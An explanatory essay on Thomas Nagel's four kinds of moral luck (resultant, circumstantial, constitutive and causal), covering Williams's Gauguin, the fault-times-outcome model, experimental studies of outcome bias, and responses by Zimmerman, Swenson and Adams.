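# Nagel's Four Kinds of Moral Luck: Resultant, Circumstantial, Constitutive and Causal

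## The control principle and Nagel's list of four kinds of luck

Moral luck concerns praise and blame for things outside a person's control. In the usual example, two equally careless drivers look down to adjust the car stereo while approaching a crossing. One hits and kills a pedestrian, while the other finds the crossing empty and gets home. Most people blame the driver who killed someone far more than the other. Yet most people also believe that nobody deserves blame for what they could not control, and neither driver controlled whether anyone would be crossing. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave this conflict its best-known form in *Moral Luck* (1979). He argued that it extends far beyond accidents, because luck also affects the situations people face, their temperaments and the causes of their choices.

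Philosophers now call the belief about control the control principle, though Nagel's own phrase is "the condition of control". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), a person is open to moral assessment only to the extent that what is being assessed depends on factors under that person's control. A corollary is that two people do not deserve different assessments if the only other differences between them come from factors beyond their control. The corollary creates the problem in the case of the drivers. They were equally careless and the pedestrian is the only difference between them, so the corollary implies that they deserve the same assessment.

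"Assessment" can mean calling a character good, an outcome terrible or an act wrong, and the control principle is not equally plausible for all of these. An earthquake is bad although nobody controls it. Most of the debate concerns praise and blame. Nagel thinks that blaming a man for what he did means judging him, which differs in kind from regretting that the thing happened or that he exists. Nagel admits that he cannot explain exactly why, but such a judgement "seems to lose its footing" once it emerges that the man had no control over the matter, while other evaluations are unaffected.

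Everyday excuses fit the principle well. Nagel mentions involuntary movement, physical force and ignorance of the circumstances. If a woman steps on your toes, you may be annoyed with her until you learn that somebody pushed her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the corollary by comparing two drivers who take every precaution and obey every rule of the road. One of them hits and kills a dog that runs out in front of the car. Few people would say that this driver deserves a worse moral verdict than the other.

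Nagel rejects the option of treating the careless drivers as a counterexample and narrowing the principle to the familiar excuses. Further cases can refute a rule that somebody has guessed at from a few clear ones, but he does not think that people hold the condition of control on that basis. In his view, when people are shown a new way in which someone lacked control, they begin to doubt the blame itself, rather than just noting an odd implication of a theory. This is a claim about how the argument strikes people, so a reader who feels no such doubt has less reason to think that there is a problem. In *Moral Luck*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics*, Andrew Khoury suggests that the principle may be "a bedrock intuition", which would explain why its defenders find so little to say in its support.

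The most famous precursor of the control principle is a passage near the start of Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which says that a good will is good because of its willing and not because of anything it achieves. Even if bad fortune left such a will with no power to carry out its purpose, and its greatest efforts accomplished nothing, Kant writes that "like a jewel, it would still shine by itself", and neither usefulness nor fruitlessness could change its worth. Nagel opens his essay with this passage and supposes that Kant would have said the same of a bad will, which would be no less guilty for having failed.

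Robert Hartman disputes that last step in *Kant Does Not Deny Resultant Moral Luck*. He argues that the jewel passage concerns the worth of a person's character, which is separate from how much praise or blame the person deserves. Elsewhere Kant does hold people responsible for some results. He thinks someone who shortens his life by intemperance is responsible for his own death, although someone who repays a debt earns no credit if the money happens to bring the creditor great fortune, since repayment was owed anyway. Hartman does not conclude that Kant thought bad results increase how much blame a person deserves, because Kant's remarks are too brief to settle it. It is therefore safer to call the view that Nagel and others test "Kantian" than to attribute it to Kant himself.

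### Williams, Gauguin and the origin of the essay

The phrase "moral luck" comes from the English philosopher Bernard Williams. In 1976 he wrote a paper titled *Moral Luck* for a symposium in a supplementary volume of the Aristotelian Society, and Nagel replied with a paper of the same title. Each later revised his paper, Nagel for his book *Mortal Questions* (1979) and Williams for a collection of 1981. Adam Smith had discussed much the same problem in 1759, as had Joel Feinberg in 1962, but neither used the phrase. In *Moral luck*, a short postscript to the exchange, Williams (1995) recalled that he had expected the phrase to suggest an oxymoron, because part of the point of morality as most people conceive it is "to provide a shelter against luck".

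Williams built his paper around a painter he calls Gauguin, without tying himself to the facts of the real Gauguin's life. (The website Information Philosopher reproduces the revised text.) This Gauguin cares about the people who have claims on him and knows that leaving will be grim for them, but he leaves anyway for a life in which he can really be a painter. Nobody can tell in advance whether he has the gift. Williams holds that only success can justify the choice, so any justification has to come after the fact. He looks for a moral rule that could have permitted the choice beforehand, but finds no workable wording. A rule for great artists begs the question, since Gauguin does not yet know whether he is one. A rule for people convinced of their own greatness would reward self-delusion. If the rule requires the conviction to be reasonable, it is hard to say what would make it so.

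How Gauguin fails also matters. If an injury on the way to Tahiti stops him from ever painting again, his project fails, but this doesn't show that his choice was wrong. Williams calls this extrinsic luck, and it leaves Gauguin neither justified nor unjustified. If he reaches Tahiti and paints but turns out to lack the talent, the failure is internal to the project, and he was wrong to go. Williams explains the difference by the standpoint from which Gauguin will later judge his decision. If he succeeds, the decision gives his life much of its meaning, and he cannot fundamentally regret it. If he lacks the talent, he has only regrets. His family would have a grievance whether or not he succeeded.

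Nagel objected, in what is now a footnote, that none of this shows that morality is subject to luck. If success cannot justify Gauguin to others but still determines his most basic feelings about what he did, the natural conclusion is that those feelings need not be moral. Under Nagel's test, a moral verdict that depends on the outcome must follow from a conditional judgement that someone could have made beforehand. Here, that judgement would be that Gauguin's decision to leave his family will be justified if he becomes a great painter and unforgivable if he does not. Williams's account gives no basis for such a judgement, because it rests on how Gauguin will come to see his own life.

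Williams replied that a person can act justifiably and still leave others with justified complaints. In politics, for example, the public may rightly approve of a decision that cheated or injured particular people, who need not accept the justification. He added that his Gauguin runs a risk within morality that a painter with no moral concerns would not run. But he also partly conceded the objection, allowing that Gauguin's justification may not be a moral one and that his luck may lie in how his life relates to morality. In the postscript he went further and asked what anyone gains by insisting that a reaction is or is not moral.

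Gerald Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, examines six readings of what Gauguin's justification might be and finds difficulties with all of them. He also turns the question in the postscript against Williams, arguing that if a defence against specifically moral criticism is worth something to Gauguin, then morality must be special after all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* objects more simply that whether a decision was rational depends on what the person had reason to believe when he made it, and nothing that happens later in Tahiti can change that.

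Nagel seems to be right on this narrow question, since a man's lack of regret is weak evidence that he did nothing he should regret. Nagel still includes an artist who abandons a wife and five children among his own cases of luck in how things turn out, but he disagrees with Williams's explanation of why that luck should count as moral. The two also ask different questions. Lang describes Williams as asking whether luck can put a person partly beyond moral assessment. The people in Nagel's central cases are clearly subject to moral assessment, and the puzzle is how much blame each of them deserves. Most later writers have taken up Nagel's question.

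### Nagel's definition and the four kinds

Nagel finds moral luck wherever something important about what a person does depends on factors outside that person's control, yet others still treat the person in that respect as "an object of moral judgment". Luck here means the absence of control. The everyday word also implies chance, which Nagel's argument does not require. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the sunrise, which nobody controls but hardly anyone would call a piece of luck.

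Read strictly, Nagel's definition describes how people judge one another, and they may be wrong to judge that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore tightens it, so that moral luck occurs only when it is *correct* to judge a person despite their lack of control. This sharpens the conflict with the control principle, because someone who holds the principle can accept that people blame the unlucky driver more and call it an error, but can't accept that they are right to blame him more.

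Nagel sorts the cases into roughly four kinds. In his order, with the names now in use, they are:

1. Constitutive luck is luck in the kind of person one is, which includes one's inclinations, capacities and temperament. A man may have an envious nature that he never chose.
2. Circumstantial luck is luck in the problems and situations one faces. A coward who never meets danger never disgraces himself.
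3. Causal luck is luck in how earlier circumstances determine one's choices. Nagel connects it with the old problem of free will.
4. Resultant luck, which some writers call outcome luck, is luck in how one's actions and projects turn out. It is all that separates the two careless drivers.

Nagel treats the four kinds of luck as a single problem because each conflicts with the same principle, that people can earn credit or blame only for the part of something that they control. He argues that if we apply this principle to all four kinds together, almost nothing is left to judge.

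Only two of the four names are Nagel's. He uses "constitutive luck" in his main text, and Williams also used the expression, apparently in a wider sense that included circumstances and causes. "Circumstantial" luck appears in Nagel's notes to the 1979 version, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the word to Daniel Statman, who edited a 1993 anthology on moral luck. Nagel describes the other two kinds but doesn't name them. Hartman, in *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality*, traces "causal luck" to Statman's anthology and "resultant luck" to Michael Zimmerman's article *Luck and moral responsibility* (1987). Older papers use other terms, including "consequential" for resultant luck, "situational" for circumstantial luck and "determining" for causal luck.

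### Agent-regret and the driver without fault

A terrible outcome alone does not make a case of moral luck. Nagel shows this with a truck driver who accidentally runs over a child, an example he shares with Williams. Williams observed that a driver who did nothing wrong will still feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. People will rightly try to comfort him by telling him that it was not his fault, but they would have doubts about a driver who took the comfort too readily.

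Williams named this feeling agent-regret. A person can feel it only about his own past actions, or actions he regards himself as having taken part in, including things he brought about without meaning to. He typically wants to make amends. For cases where compensation is due, Williams proposes asking whether the driver's unease would go away if he learned that an insurance company had paid the victim. If it would, he sees the harm as an outsider would, as a loss that somebody had to make good. A driver with agent-regret may feel that he should do something himself, even when nothing he can do would repair the loss.

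The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a deflationary account of the driver's special regret. Drivers can almost never be certain that they did everything possible. This one might have driven a little more slowly or noticed the child sooner, so it is rational for him to wonder whether he was at fault. This is plausible for real drivers, but it does not fully explain the regret of Williams's driver, who is faultless by stipulation, unless one adds that his regret would or should disappear once he became sure of his innocence. I suspect most people would not expect it to disappear.

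Nagel accepts that the faultless driver will feel terrible, but denies that this is yet moral bad luck, because the driver has nothing to reproach himself with. Bad luck has changed how he feels, and perhaps the rest of his life, but there was no fault for the child's death to make worse. Likewise, one would expect the two careful drivers in the dog example to react differently, but neither deserves a worse assessment. Luck can add to a person's blame for an outcome only if the person has first contributed some fault, however small. If the truck driver had failed to have his brakes checked recently, and that failure contributed to the death, then on Nagel's view he would blame himself for the death as well as for the missed check.

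## Luck in how actions turn out

The truck driver who missed his brake check is a simple case of resultant luck. Nagel thinks the driver would have had to blame himself only slightly if no child had run into the road, though his negligence would have been the same. Nagel's many similar cases fall into three groups: negligence, attempts, and decisions under uncertainty.

### Negligence, attempts and gambles

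The other negligence cases involve graver faults. In one, a drunk driver swerves onto the sidewalk. If he kills pedestrians, he is to blame for their deaths and will probably be prosecuted for manslaughter. If the sidewalk is empty, his offence is far less serious, and he and others will reproach him much less. In another case, someone leaves the bath running with a baby in it.

Popular versions often merge two of Nagel's cases into a story about two drunk drivers, one of whom hits a child. In Nagel's version, the driver who hits the child is a truck driver who missed a brake check and is never described as drunk. The drunk driver appears in a separate case, where he endangers pedestrians. The difference matters because drunk driving is a serious wrong even when nobody is harmed, so the unlucky drunk driver would deserve a good deal of blame anyway. Missing a brake check is a minor lapse,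 so luck accounts for nearly all of the truck driver's blame.

A would-be murderer may fail because a bird flies into the path of the bullet or the victim happens to be wearing a bullet-proof vest. Nagel points out that the law punishes attempted murder less than murder, however similar the intentions and motives. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American Model Penal Code prescribes the same punishment for attempts and completed crimes, at least for some offences. The legal difference is also weaker evidence about morality than the driving cases, since lawmakers may have other reasons for it, such as deterrence.

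Nagel's examples of decisions under uncertainty come mostly from history. In 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, signed the Munich agreement, which let Hitler take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. If Hitler had then died of a heart attack, Nagel writes, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs, but his action would not be the great moral disaster that made his name a household word. The Decembrists, who persuaded Russian troops to revolt against Tsar Nicholas I in 1825, would have been heroes if they had established a constitutional regime. They failed, and Nagel holds them partly responsible for the terrible punishments that the troops suffered. Nagel denies that a person in such a position must have some choice that is safe from reproach, given what he knows at the time, because "how things turn out determines what he has done".

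Nagel argues that verdicts that depend on how an action turns out are not just moods brought on by the result, because people can state them before they know the result. A parent who remembers leaving her baby in the bath realises, as she runs upstairs, that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it has not. A revolutionary knows beforehand that success will justify him and that failure will make him responsible for much useless suffering. A bystander could make the same conditional judgements, so, unlike the verdict on Williams's Gauguin, they do not depend on how the person feels afterwards. Nagel adds that some acts are so bad or so risky that no result could make them right.

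This argument shows that the verdicts are more than passing reactions, but they could still be mistaken. A football fan can predict before a match that he will call the manager a fool if the team loses, but predicting the verdict does not make it fair.

### Fault multiplied by outcome

Nagel suggests that for negligence and attempts, overall culpability seems to correspond to the fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. To illustrate with invented numbers, a missed brake check could count as 1 unit of fault and drunk driving as 4, while a death could count as 10 units of seriousness and a harmless trip as 0.

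| Case | Fault | Seriousness | Fault × seriousness | Fault × (1 + seriousness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless driver, child dies | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Unchecked brakes, no harm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unchecked brakes, child dies | 1 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Drunk driver, no harm | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Drunk driver, pedestrian dies | 4 | 10 | 40 | 44 |

The simple product correctly assigns no blame to the faultless driver, however much harm results. But it also assigns no blame to a negligent driver who gets home safely, and Nagel says that such a driver deserves slight blame. The last column therefore adds 1 to the seriousness before multiplying, which gives blame a baseline for the fault itself and a part that grows with the harm. The baseline has to depend on the fault, because adding the same amount for everyone would make the faultless driver blameworthy too.

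Even with this repair, the formula assigns more blame to the driver who missed a brake check and killed a child (11) than to the drunk driver who hurt nobody (4). The control principle would reverse that ranking, because the drunk driver was far more at fault. The formula also fails for decisions under uncertainty, where, as Nagel notes, the verdict can even change from positive to negative. Suppose a successful revolution counts as −3 units of seriousness. A revolutionary with 1 unit of fault then scores −2, which presumably means credit, and one with 4 units scores −8, so the more reckless of the two would earn more praise.

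Nagel offers the product only as a description of how people seem to judge. He says the practice looks irrational given the control principle. It resembles strict liability, the legal rule that holds people liable for harm without proof of fault. The obvious remedy is to judge only the will behind a choice and ignore everything that happened afterwards. Adam Smith recommended this, but admitted that hardly anyone's feelings follow the rule. Most of Nagel's critics defend some version of Smith's rule and try to explain why ordinary judgements seem to break it.

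### Blame for more things, or more blame

Michael Zimmerman draws a distinction that lets him accept part of what Nagel says. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the scope of responsibility is what a person is responsible for, and its degree is how responsible or blameworthy the person is. A gunman who hits his target is responsible for a death. A gunman who fires in the same way and hits a passing bird is not. Zimmerman holds that the two are nevertheless to blame to the same degree, and that the control principle applies only to degree. (He extends this reasoning to the other kinds of luck, with stranger results.)

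The distinction between scope and degree fits much of what Nagel says. The parent on the stairs knows she may have *done* something awful, and Zimmerman can agree, since this concerns scope. He disagrees with Nagel only about degree, for example, when Nagel says the lucky drunk driver deserves much less reproach.

*Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck* describes a similar view in criminal law, held by the legal scholar Andrew Simester. He argues that a bad outcome makes a defendant culpable for a worse wrong, and that the name of the crime should reflect this. But he thinks the defendant is no more blameworthy and should not be punished more heavily. His argument does not rely on the usual claim that the outcome was beyond the defendant's control.

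Distinguishing the scope of blame from its degree does not prove that the degree stays the same when the scope grows. Hartman accepts that a drunk driver who kills someone is no worse a person than one who kills no one, but he argues that the driver who kills has a worse moral record and so deserves more resentment. Zimmerman and those who agree with him need to explain why the worse record should not add to the blame.

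Talbert (2024) holds in *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes* that blame consists of attitudes such as resentment, and that resentment is fitting only when someone has shown too little regard for others. A killer's malice shows such disregard, but the death adds nothing to what was already in the intention. Talbert supports the point with two cases from the philosopher Sara Bernstein. In the first, two assassins shoot a victim, and either shot alone would have killed him. In the second, the victim is hardier and dies only because both shots hit him.

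Philosophers disagree about which assassins contributed more to the death. If causing something means transferring energy to it, each assassin in the first case contributed more, because each delivered enough to kill. If it means making a difference, each assassin in the second case contributed more, because the victim would have survived if either had not fired. Bernstein thinks responsibility is proportional to causal contribution. Talbert answers that someone who switches from one theory of causation to the other learns nothing about how much to resent any of the assassins. If causal contribution doesn't affect blame, the outcome presumably doesn't either, because an outcome could affect how much people are to blame only through their part in causing it.

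A defender of resultant luck could reply that causal contributions do not vary in size, and that anyone who causes a death deserves the full extra blame. Another of Bernstein's cases challenges this reply. Billy fills a traveller's canteen with a poison that kills by dehydration. Suzy, who also wants the traveller dead, steals the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst in the desert. If the poison would have killed sooner than thirst did, Suzy only delayed the death, and people do not usually count delaying a death as causing it. If the poison would have killed more slowly, she hastened the death and looks much more like its cause. Talbert finds it implausible that Suzy's blameworthiness should depend on how fast Billy's poison worked.

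Talbert's argument is convincing if blame is a response to disregard. Someone who thinks that blame also responds to what a person did can reject this starting point, but must then explain why the result should make resentment more fitting. Lang had already tried to explain this in *Strokes of Luck* (2021). In his example, Dylan and Akira each press a button at random, knowing that either button will injure somebody innocent. Dylan's button kills ten people, while Akira's breaks one person's arm. Lang argues that the results make Dylan's intention worse than Akira's. Talbert grants that Dylan's intention is more regrettable, but denies that it showed greater disregard. He seems to be right, since the two made the same choice with the same information.

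David Enoch (2019) compares moral judgement with judgements of rationality. A basketball coach has to choose who takes the last shot of a tied game. Whether she chose well depends on the probabilities available to her, and a miss does not make a good choice irrational. People can therefore evaluate a decision without regard to its result, and Enoch argues that moral evaluation can work the same way. He adds that such evaluations are worth having because they predict future conduct better than a single result does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people often do use past results to predict behaviour, whether or not doing so is rational.

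Nagel accepts that a choice can be assessed by what the person could have known, and denies only that this is the end of the matter. The coach example is a good answer to anyone who thinks that all evaluation must wait for results, but to refute Nagel, Enoch must also claim that blame resembles the assessment of the coach. That is plausible for Chamberlain, whose decision was a judgement about risk. It is less obvious for the parent, because calling her choice foolish does not capture what people would hold against her.

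### Moore's defence

The legal philosopher Michael Moore accepts resultant luck, and he bases his argument on how people react. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he relies on the facts that people resent those who cause harm more than those who try and fail, and that they feel guiltier when they cause harm themselves. People facing a decision also feel that its consequences matter to the moral quality of their choice. Moore argues that the simplest explanation of these reactions is the best, which is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy.

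Moore also denies that this conflicts with ordinary beliefs about luck. He says that in everyday speech, luck means something freakish, far from the normal course of events. Suppose one gunman hits his target, while a freak wind deflects the bullet of another who fired in the same way. Nobody would say that the first was lucky to hit, or that he lacked control over the killing because he did not control the wind. Moore accepts that morality is immune to freakish luck, but he thinks people mistake this idea for the much stronger control principle.

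This is an attractive reading of how people talk about gunmen, but it works less well for the truck driver. A child running out just as worn brakes fail is freakish by most standards, so by Moore's own test the driver might escape the extra blame that Nagel gives him. A defender of the control principle can also accept that freakishness sometimes excuses people and still hold that lack of control does too.

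Moore's main argument depends on there being no better explanation of the reactions, and Susan Wolf (2001) proposes one. She describes a "nameless virtue" of taking responsibility for one's actions and their consequences, even beyond what one is responsible for. Like generosity, it means giving more than justice requires. A driver who killed a child and felt no worse than a driver who got home safely would lack this virtue, and observers would be right to think less of him. Wolf suggests that observers then confuse what he ought to take upon himself with what he deserves. Her account explains agent-regret well, since even a faultless driver can have the virtue.

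Moore replies that once we admit that greater self-blame is appropriate after greater harm, we have no good reason to deny moral luck. This conclusion is too hasty, because Wolf's driver could accept special duties to the family without believing that he deserves more blame. Darren Domsky's criticism is more damaging. People want the unlucky driver to reproach himself more, but they also judge him more blameworthy, and Wolf does not explain this judgement.

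Another reply is that outcomes are evidence of intentions. Observers rarely know exactly what someone intended or how strongly, and success is some sign that the person was seriously committed to the plan. On this view, people blame the successful murderer more because they are surer of his intentions, and they would blame both men equally if they knew that both were equally determined. This reply cannot justify a difference in blame in Nagel's own cases, where the intentions are the same by stipulation and a bird that blocks the bullet is no evidence about the person who fired. It does predict that the difference will shrink when people can see that only the outcome differs, and psychologists have tested that prediction.

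### When people compare the two cases

Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), used a story close to Nagel's bath example. Anna leaves her two-year-old son standing beside the bath for five minutes while she answers the phone, and comes back to find him drowned. Beth does the same, but her son is still where she left him. In one study, 196 participants each read about only one mother and rated her on seven-point scales. In another, 95 read both stories and rated both mothers. All participants came from an online platform in the United States.

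The table gives the effect of the outcome as Cohen's *d*, which measures the gap between two average ratings in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Judgement | Effect when people read one story | Effect when people read both | Share who rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
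| Permissibility | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

The results were similar for a toymaker who fails to test his paint for lead. Among 254 people who read only one ending, the ending had an effect of 0.33 on blame and 1.07 on punishment. Of 320 people who read both endings, 83% blamed the two toymakers equally, but only 55% thought they deserved equal punishment.

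A further study, with 566 participants, tested why people who see only one case judge the unlucky mother more harshly. Participants did not think that Anna knew or believed more about the danger than Beth did. But they put the average probability of an accident at 59% when the boy drowned and 47% when he did not, and they agreed more strongly that Anna *should* have seen a high risk. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more likely once it has happened. In the toymaker study, the effect on blame was no longer significant after Kneer and Machery controlled for perceived probability and negligence, though a direct effect on punishment remained. The evidence reply was therefore roughly right about blame, except that people seem to infer negligence from the harm, rather than intention as the reply suggested.

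Kneer and Skoczeń's follow-up, *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023), reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In the main story, a strawberry farmer whose workers live near a river spends the flood-protection money on their kitchens. The outcome effect on blame was 0.70 among 169 people who read one ending and 0.49 among 84 who read both. In another experiment, with 169 participants, an expert witness stated that the chance of a flood had been 5%. Differences in perceived probability and negligence were then no longer significant, but an effect of 0.38 on blame remained. In a second story, about a driver speeding through an intersection, the remaining effect was 0.40. So hindsight bias explains much of the extra blame, but probably not all of it.

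Punishment follows a different pattern from blame. In two studies of a driver, *They should have known better* found that outcome affected blame only slightly, mostly through judgements of negligence. Most participants assigned high punishment only when the driver was negligent and the outcome was bad. This is close to Nagel's product of fault and seriousness, so he may have described how people punish more accurately than how they blame.

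Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle of resultant luck does not arise, because most people do not blame the unlucky person more when they compare the cases. This weakens Moore's argument, which depends on people's reactions being both widespread and hard to explain otherwise. It does less damage to Nagel's position, because he observed that judgements people have argued themselves out of "reappear involuntarily as soon as the argument is over". Roughly the same thing happens when participants see only one case, as people usually do in ordinary life.

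The wording of the questions also limits the conclusion. Participants rated how blameworthy Anna was "for leaving her son alone", which both mothers did. Nobody asked them whether she was to blame for his death, so a participant who thought she was could still have rated the two mothers the same. The stories also all involve risky or negligent conduct, and none resembles a foiled murder or failed revolution.

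The majority's view also can't settle what Anna deserves. Most participants rated her and Beth the same, and they overlooked something if Moore is right, while the control principle implies that the minority who blamed Anna more were mistaken. The experiments bear on this dispute because they show that much of the extra blame depends on the belief that Anna ran a greater risk than Beth, which is false in these stories.

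## Luck in circumstances, character and causes

Anna and Beth both left a child beside a bath, so anyone who wants to blame them equally can point to what both did. It is harder to find a shared act like this when luck affects whether a person faces a choice at all.

### The officer, the emigrant and the utopian

Nagel's best-known examples come from Nazi Germany. A man who became a concentration camp officer might have lived quietly and harmed nobody if the Nazis had never taken power. Another man, who lived a quiet and harmless life in Argentina, might have become a camp officer if he had not left Germany on business in 1930. Later writers usually turn these cases into a comparison between a collaborator and an emigrant who have the same character and differ only in that the emigrant left Germany.

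Ordinary German citizens could have opposed the Nazi regime heroically or behaved badly, and Nagel thinks most of them are culpable for failing this test. People in other countries never faced it. Some of them would have behaved just as badly, but they did not, so Nagel holds that they are not culpable in the same way. He admits that this may seem irrational on reflection, but he thinks our moral attitudes would be unrecognisable if we stopped judging people for what they actually do.

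Norvin Richards disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that what people deserve depends on what they would have done, and that their actual conduct is merely our best evidence of this. On his view, we may not know enough to condemn the emigrant, but he deserves condemnation as much as the collaborator does.

Michael Zimmerman takes this idea furthest, using two assassins. George shoots and kills his target, while Georg has the same plan but cannot shoot because a truck blocks his view. Zimmerman applies his distinction between the scope and the degree of blame, and concludes that Georg is to blame for less but is just as blameworthy. The emigrant is a harder case because he never planned to collaborate. Zimmerman accepts that the emigrant is not to blame for anything, but holds that he is still responsible "tout court", or simply responsible, because he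 would freely have done what the collaborator did if he had been in the same position.

Zimmerman extends this reasoning to character. Suppose a man insults Georg, and Georg spares him only because Georg is too timid to shoot, too thick-skinned to mind, or too deaf to hear the insults. If Georg would have killed the man but for that trait, he is as blameworthy as a killer. Zimmerman makes a possible exception only for traits so essential that a person without them would be somebody else. It follows that everyone deserves praise and blame for countless things they never did but would have done if their circumstances or character had been different.

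In *Moral Luck Defended*, Hanna (2012) tests Zimmerman's view with the hypothetical case of Jenny, who grew up in a stable, isolated utopia. She lacks some of the traits that would help her resist tyranny, and she would collaborate in conditions like those of Nazi Germany. Zimmerman's view implies that she is as culpable as an actual collaborator, which Hanna finds implausible. He argues that people are culpable when they respond too weakly to good reasons. Jenny has no strong reason to worry about how she would behave under a dictatorship, so she has not responded too weakly to one.

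Hanna also explains why equal blame sounds more plausible for the two assassins. The truck frustrated a plan that Georg already had, whereas the emigrant and Jenny had no such plan. This seems right, and it suggests that Zimmerman's verdict on Georg depends more on what Georg actually intended than on what he would have done.

Some philosophers also doubt that there is any fact about what a person would freely have done. Zimmerman responds that probabilities would be enough. If there was a 99% probability that Georg would have fired, perhaps he is 99% as responsible as George. Hanna imagines that Georg gets a clear shot and decides not to take it. On Zimmerman's proposal, Georg was almost as culpable as a murderer just before he decided, and then absolved himself by not committing the murder.

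Rik Peels's more modest version counts only situations that could easily have arisen. This would presumably excuse Jenny but not an emigrant whose business trip nearly fell through. Hartman objects that fairness does not support this cut-off, since people lack control over both remote and near possibilities.

Hanna's most useful argument is that the control principle does not entail its corollary. The principle limits what we can assess a person for. The corollary says that people deserve the same assessment if they differ only in matters beyond their control. George controlled whether he committed murder, and Georg controlled his plans, so under the principle we can assess each of them for what he controlled. The two assessments have to match only if we also accept the corollary, which Hanna rejects.

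### Equal chances of praise and blame

Many philosophers defend the corollary by appealing to fairness. Swenson, in *Moral Luck, Free Will Theodicies, and Theological Determinism*, tries to address the concern about fairness without blaming people who were never tested. He proposes that everyone has the same prospects of earning praise and avoiding blame, because a right choice earns more praise when it is hard and a wrong choice earns more blame when the right one was easy.

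The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the proposal with two women who walk along a river. Alice sees a drowning child, while Claire meets nobody. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Alice will rescue the child and earn 10 units of praise, and a 10% chance that she will not and will earn 90 units of blame. Her expected desert, meaning the average over many repetitions of the same situation, is

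0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 9 − 9 = 0.

Claire has no choice to make, so her expected desert is also zero. Meeting the child therefore gives Alice no advantage or disadvantage before she acts.

The sum comes to zero only if the chance of acting rightly times the credit equals the chance of acting wrongly times the blame. Swenson applies this to two men who are each offered $10,000 to commit a murder. Abe is 50% likely to accept, and would earn 25 units of credit for refusing or 25 of blame for accepting. Chase is naturally virtuous and 90% likely to refuse, so he would earn only 10 units of credit for refusing but 90 of blame for accepting. If both men killed, Chase would deserve more than three times as much blame as Abe for the same crime. Swenson welcomes this result because he thinks we should hold people to a higher standard when acting well comes easily to them. But by the same rule, a man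 who was 90% likely to kill would earn 90 units of credit for refusing and only 10 of blame for killing, which seems lenient.

Hartman doubts that degrees of praise and blame are precise enough to balance in this way. He adds that people do not choose how risky their moral tests will be, and that someone may have a better record than they would have had under different tests.

Equal prospects also do not produce equal desert. If Alice lets the child drown, she ends up at −90 while Claire stays at zero. Alice's choice explains part of this difference, but she could not have made that choice without a child in the river. Swenson accepts that a person who fails a test is more blameworthy than one who never took it, and argues only that this is not unfair. His proposal therefore leaves circumstantial moral luck in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the further difficulty that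 people can sometimes be blameworthy without having exercised any agency. If Alice is to blame for failing to notice the child, for example, she differs from Claire because of the opportunity she had, not because of a free choice.

### Blame for what a person is like

Circumstances also shape character. Kahn, in *What Makes Circumstantial Luck Different and Why it Matters*, describes Oskar Stöhr and Jack Yufe, identical twins born in Trinidad in 1933. Their parents soon separated, and their mother took Stöhr to Germany, where he grew up Catholic and joined the Hitler Youth. Yufe stayed with his father, grew up Jewish and later served in the Israeli navy. Kahn treats this as circumstantial luck spread over time, and reserves constitutive luck for traits essential to a person's identity. Nagel's category also includes traits that are not essential.

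Nagel's main example is an envious person, who hates other people's greater success. This person may congratulate his rivals warmly and do nothing to spoil their success, but he is still envious, and others can condemn him for it. A conceited person may likewise keep his self-satisfaction secret. Earlier choices may have contributed to such vices, and effort may weaken them, but Nagel thinks they are largely a matter of bad luck.

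Kant replies, as Nagel presents him, that morality demands virtue of everyone, so virtue must be possible for everyone. A man who is cold by temperament may find kindness harder than a sympathetic man, but he can still do his duty. Kant even suggests that such a man could give himself a far higher worth than a good-natured temperament would. It makes sense to regret his coldness, but not to condemn him for it, since condemnation implies that he should not be like that.

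This answer protects the envious person who behaves perfectly from blame. It doesn't remove luck from moral life, because on this view some people still have to struggle to do what others do easily. Nagel adds that people go on condemning envy even after hearing the argument.

In *Involuntary Sins*, Adams (1985) argues that people deserve blame for anger, jealousy and contempt, even though these are not normally under their voluntary control. He counts something as under a person's voluntary control if the person would do it if and only if he fully tried, chose or meant to. In one of his examples, two people in a quarrel wrong each other about equally. One behaves badly, while the other behaves almost impeccably but clings to being in the right. The second person's fault is self-righteousness, which he could not get rid of simply by deciding to.

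The usual reply is that people are to blame for such attitudes only if earlier voluntary acts or omissions produced them. Adams answers with a case of ingratitude. Suppose you realise that you resent someone who has made sacrifices for you, because you hate being in her debt. Earlier ungrateful acts cannot explain your guilt, since you did them because you were already ungrateful. Perhaps you should have noticed the fault and fought it, but you failed to notice because you cared more about thinking well of yourself than about the truth, which is another involuntary fault. Each attempt to find a voluntary origin leads to another attitude you did not choose.

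Adams applies the same view to beliefs. The philosopher Alan Donagan had suggested that an officer raised from childhood in the Hitler Youth might not be culpable for failing to understand his duty to noncombatants. Adams replies that the officer's beliefs are part of who he is morally, however he acquired them. His upbringing gives him a claim to mercy but does not exempt him from blame. But in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adams holds people directly responsible for a state of mind only if they are responding to information rich enough for a fairly adequate ethical understanding of its object. This condition would presumably excuse a baby's rage.

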